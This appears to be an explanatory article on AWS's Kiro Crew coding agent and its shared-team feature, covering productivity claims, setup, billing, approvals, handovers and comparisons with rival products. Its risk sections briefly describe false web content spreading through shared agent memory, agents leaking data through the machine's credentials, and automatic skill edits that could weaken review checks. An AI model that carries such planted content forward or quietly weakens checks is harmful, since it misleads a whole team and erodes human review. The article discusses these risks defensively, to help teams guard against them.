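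AWS also advertises large productivity gains. Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* reports a median gain of 4.5 times for teams in a pilot at Amazon's stores business. It also reports that six engineers took 76 days to complete a project planned for 30 developers over at least a year. According to GeekWire, one engineer took a day and a half to finish a Kiro feature that was estimated to take four weeks. The last two examples compare actual work with forecasts, which may have been too high. AWS also had an incentive to choose its best cases. None of these figures measures Kiro Crew on its own.

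### Independent tests of Kiro Crew

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled evaluation of Kiro Crew. Nobody outside AWS seems to have compared developers' results on the same tasks with and without it.

User reports also provide little evidence. According to InfoQ, early users were trying Kiro Crew on build system changes, automated dependency updates and scheduled jobs. Their comments are first impressions and don't include how many runs produced something worth merging. *I Tried Amazon's Kiro.dev For 5 Days* (romavm, 2025) is more detailed and rates Kiro as "a below mid-level dev", but it covers a different product with older models, a year before Kiro Crew's release.

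Public code gives only a partial record of Kiro's work. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, counts 2,369 public commits attributed to Kiro in the latest full week of its data. It warns that Kiro has no documented default for marking its commits, so the count omits an unknown amount of work.

A team could run a small trial by taking 20 similar tasks from its backlog and randomly assigning ten to Kiro Crew and ten to its current method. For each task, it should record the minutes people spend writing the request, reviewing the result and repairing it, then check for faults a month later. It should also count discarded runs, because leaving them out would make Kiro Crew look better than it is.

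## Sharing agents across a team

AWS designed Kiro Crew for one person. At launch, Kiro called it "a personal AI agent", and much of the program is still built for a single owner. Suppose a developer named Ana has taught her agents how her team reviews database changes, and has scheduled a check for outdated packages every Monday. When Ana goes on leave, the lessons stay on her computer and the reports go to her private messages. If a job stops for approval, nobody else can answer, and if her laptop is off, the job doesn't run.

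A colleague can partly get around this by restoring a snapshot of Ana's memory and schedules on another machine, but later changes to one copy won't reach the other. A user can also manage several remote installations from one place, though this feature seems meant for one person with several machines. Kiro Crew's bot for Microsoft Teams, however, lets someone continue a dashboard session only if the settings allow exactly one email address, so that, in Kiro's words, "there is one clear owner".

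### What the team shares

AWS announced Shared Kiro Crew at re:Invent on 30 November 2026 and included it in version 0.14.0. A shared crew is a Kiro Crew installation on a remote machine that several colleagues can open from their own copies of the program. *AWS Launches Shared Kiro Crew for Coding Teams* (Lojo, 2026) reports that these colleagues work with the same memory, skills and schedules. *AWS Opens re:Invent 2026 With a Rebuilt Amplify, Shared Kiro Crews* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the crew can also have standing jobs, such as reviewing code or keeping dependencies up to date, and that every member can correct its mistakes.

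In practice, a shared crew is closer to a shared computer. いわさ, who set one up in early December, concluded that the team shares the whole running environment, not the abilities of individual agents. The lessons on Ana's laptop therefore probably stay there until somebody adds them to the shared crew. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the feature differently, as a workspace where coding bots learn from each other.

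The setup that いわさ describes has five steps:

1. An administrator creates the shared crew in the AWS console by entering a name.
2. The organisation supplies a machine that runs Kiro Crew. いわさ used Lightsail, AWS's simple server rental service. The console also has a route for EKS, AWS's service for running groups of containers.
3. The administrator creates an access key, which the console shows only once, stores it on the machine and changes a few settings.
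4. The administrator adds users from the organisation's directory. Each must already have a paid Kiro seat.
5. Each user signs in to a local copy of Kiro Crew, where the shared crew appears automatically beside the local one.

### Availability and source code

On 1 December, Faisal wrote that AWS had not stated a price or availability. Within days, いわさ had created a shared crew from the ordinary AWS console and mentioned no application or waiting list. The feature therefore appears open to any organisation that meets the billing conditions, though perhaps not in every region. The summary of Lojo's article mentions "a limited pilot", which may mean a small trial by the customer rather than restricted access.

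The shared version of Kiro Crew is probably only partly open source. The shared machine runs Kiro Crew's public code, but the console, user list and billing are AWS services, which the machine joins by connecting to an AWS address. A developer could copy the public code and change how a crew behaves, but would have to replace those services to share the crew without AWS.

### Who can see and approve the work

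Everyone on the shared crew can see every session. When いわさ opened the crew as a newly added user, he or she found a chat from before it was shared. New messages and replies also appeared for other users as they came in. A team that turns an existing installation into a shared crew should delete private chats first or start with a new installation.

It is less clear who can approve an agent's actions. Lojo writes that sharing changes who can direct the agent. いわさ describes how to add users but mentions no separate roles for reading, directing and approving. It is safest to assume that any member can approve anything until a test shows otherwise.

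### Who pays

A shared crew requires credit pooling, in which an organisation's users draw on one balance. According to Kiro's *Onboarding quickstart*, updated on 9 November 2026, new profiles (a profile is an organisation's Kiro account within AWS) use pooling, as do existing profiles with no subscriptions. Some organisations still have individual subscriptions, and いわさ warns that these don't cover shared crews.

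いわさ found that creating the crew added a seat for the crew itself, at $20 a month, on top of the seat for each user. The organisation also pays for the machine.

According to Lojo, each crew has its own budget for model use, and its scheduled jobs count towards it instead of a developer's quota. Chats in the shared crew probably count towards it too, because the machine signs in with the crew's key. いわさ saw a limit of 999,999 credits in the local app, which looks like a placeholder for no limit. Administrators should set a real cap before anyone schedules a job.

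### One correction becomes a review rule

Suppose the crew reviews a pull request and misses a database change that nobody could undo. Ana's colleague Ben tells the agent that every such change needs a rollback script. Only Ben's agents would learn this in a personal installation, but in a shared crew the correction can become part of the code review skill, which the agents then use on everybody's pull requests.

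A rule like this belongs in a skill file, where people can read it and correct the wording. According to Lojo, teams can also let the crew create or revise skills automatically. This is convenient for build commands but riskier for review rules, because an automatic edit could weaken a check without anyone deciding to.

### A migration that changes hands

Suppose that on Thursday Ana uses the shared crew to start the Node.js to Go migration from the earlier example. The first four steps pass overnight. The fifth deploys the new service to the staging server, a test copy of the live system, and the spec requires a person's approval first. Ana is away on Friday, so Ben has to finish the job.

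The conversation, the branch and the saved progress are on the shared machine, so Ben switches his own Kiro Crew to the shared one and opens the session. Kiro's version 0.13.0 added several features that help here. When a session is waiting for someone, a card shows a recap and the full text of each approval request. The Git panel lists everything the branch has changed since it split from the main code. Ben can also type `/fork` and a question to continue in a copy of the conversation, which keeps his questions out of the original. He should tell the agent in the copy not to edit anything, since it may be working in the same folder as the original agent.

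| | Ana, before she leaves | Ben, before he approves |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Nothing the job needs exists only on her laptop | The branch matches the spec, and the tests pass with the latest main code |
| Reasons | The decisions file includes anything she settled in person or in another chat | The recap agrees with the decisions file and the diff |
| Access | The job doesn't rely on her personal login | The command deploys to staging, using an account that can't change the live system |
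| Pending action | She has written down what the approval will start | Nobody has already answered the request or deployed by hand |
| Responsibility | Ben has agreed to take over | His name is on the pull request |

If colleagues merged other work on Friday morning, Thursday's test results don't cover the combined code, so Ben should update the branch and run the tests again. If they fail, he denies the deployment and has the agent fix the fault.

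いわさ tested sharing with ordinary chats, not with a long task. Before relying on this kind of handover, a team should create a harmless task with an approval gate and check that a second member can find the task and answer the approval request.

### Where sharing causes trouble

The agents use the credentials on the shared machine, no matter who is asking. If the crew can read the payroll repository, a member without access to it could learn its contents by asking an agent or reading a colleague's session. AWS gives each crew its own identity, so the agents don't have to use one developer's logins, and an organisation can create separate crews for separate groups. The safest rule is to give a crew only the access that all its members already have. That can mean paying for several crews, since each one appears to need its own seat and machine. Policy files can further limit all the agents on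 a machine, but they don't replace separate crews.

Shared memory also spreads mistakes. If Ana's "use pnpm, not npm" is right for one project and wrong for another, everyone's agents may follow it in both. A false claim from a web page could reach the whole team the same way. AWS says on Kiro's product page that people can "inspect, edit, or remove anything it carries forward", but this helps only after somebody notices the problem. To prevent such mistakes from spreading, a team can keep its review rules in the repository, where changing one takes a pull request, and have one person read the crew's new lessons every week.

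Responsibility for merged code can become unclear too. Many companies don't let developers approve their own pull requests. If the crew opens a pull request under its own account, the code host lists the crew as the author, and the developer who directed the work may be able to approve it alone. Kiro Crew's signed log records approvals, but AWS designed it for installations with one owner, so the team should have two members approve one action each and check whether both names appear in the log. The team also needs a rule, such as having whoever approves the last step sign the pull request and a different person merge it.

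Analysts and companies expect collaborative agents to require organisational change, according to LeMagIT's *Harnais IA* (2026). In Millward's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026), AWS's chief marketing officer, Julia White, similarly advises customers to redesign their processes from a blank page, saying they have had disappointing results from "taking their existing processes and just shoving AI and agents into it". White was promoting AWS's partners, who sell that kind of help, so her advice isn't neutral. But a shared crew does create new work, because somebody has to maintain the machine, remove bad lessons and answer approval requests when the person who started a job is away.

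### Other companies' team features

LeMagIT reports that AWS, like OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, is betting on collaboration among agents, developers and business staff. The table describes the other three companies' cloud coding agents as of early 2026, and the companies may have added more since.

| Product | What colleagues can share | Who hosts the agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Kiro Crew | Sessions, memory, skills and schedules | The customer, with AWS handling access and billing |
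| OpenAI's Codex | Requests in a Slack thread, and the resulting pull requests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Sessions that their owner makes visible to the team, and skills | Anthropic |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Pull requests, and memories about a repository | GitHub |

AWS's design suits a team whose agents need tools or networks that only the team's own machines can reach. But the team has to maintain the machine, and members get less privacy than with Claude Code, where the owner of a session decides whether to share it.

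Two other products separate users more carefully. One, from SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok models, offers bots with shared skills but keeps each person's conversations private and stores separate memories for each user, according to *Team Bots* (2026). This prevents one person's preference from affecting everybody, but a colleague who takes over a task can't read the private conversation behind it.

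Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build, lets teammates steer the same running agent. According to Cursor's *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work* (7 December 2026), these agents run under team-owned accounts but use each person's own authorisation, attribution and billing. If this works as described, it should be much easier to tell who asked for a change, and harder to borrow a colleague's access.

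### Running a small pilot

A sensible pilot lasts about six weeks and involves four or five developers who already have access to the same repositories. They should use a new installation, a repository where mistakes are easy to fix, and accounts that can open pull requests but can't deploy to the live system. One standing job, such as dependency updates, is enough. One member should maintain the crew, and the team should set a credit cap for it on the first day.

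For two weeks beforehand, the team should record how long a colleague needs to take over unfinished work, so that it has something to compare with. During the pilot it should count:

- the minutes from opening someone else's session to making a decision, and any questions to the absent colleague
- the time people spend reviewing and repairing the crew's pull requests, including the ones they reject
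- the lessons that somebody later corrects or removes
- each time a member sees or uses something they shouldn't have access to
- the credits used and the hours spent on maintenance

In an invented example, the developers already have seats, the extra seat costs $20 a month, and the server costs $80 a month. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, the monthly total equals one hour of work. If maintenance takes another four hours a month, handovers would have to save five hours a month to break even, not counting credits. With ten handovers a month, each would have to save 30 minutes.

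The team should agree in advance on the conditions for adding more people. Reasonable ones are that handovers save more time than the crew takes to run, that the crew's pull requests need no more repair than the team's other work, and that a named person is responsible for every merged change. If a member even once reaches data they shouldn't see, the team has reason to stop and divide the crew, even if everything else went well. If the handovers save time but the standing job produces pull requests nobody wants, the team can keep the shared sessions and turn off the schedule.
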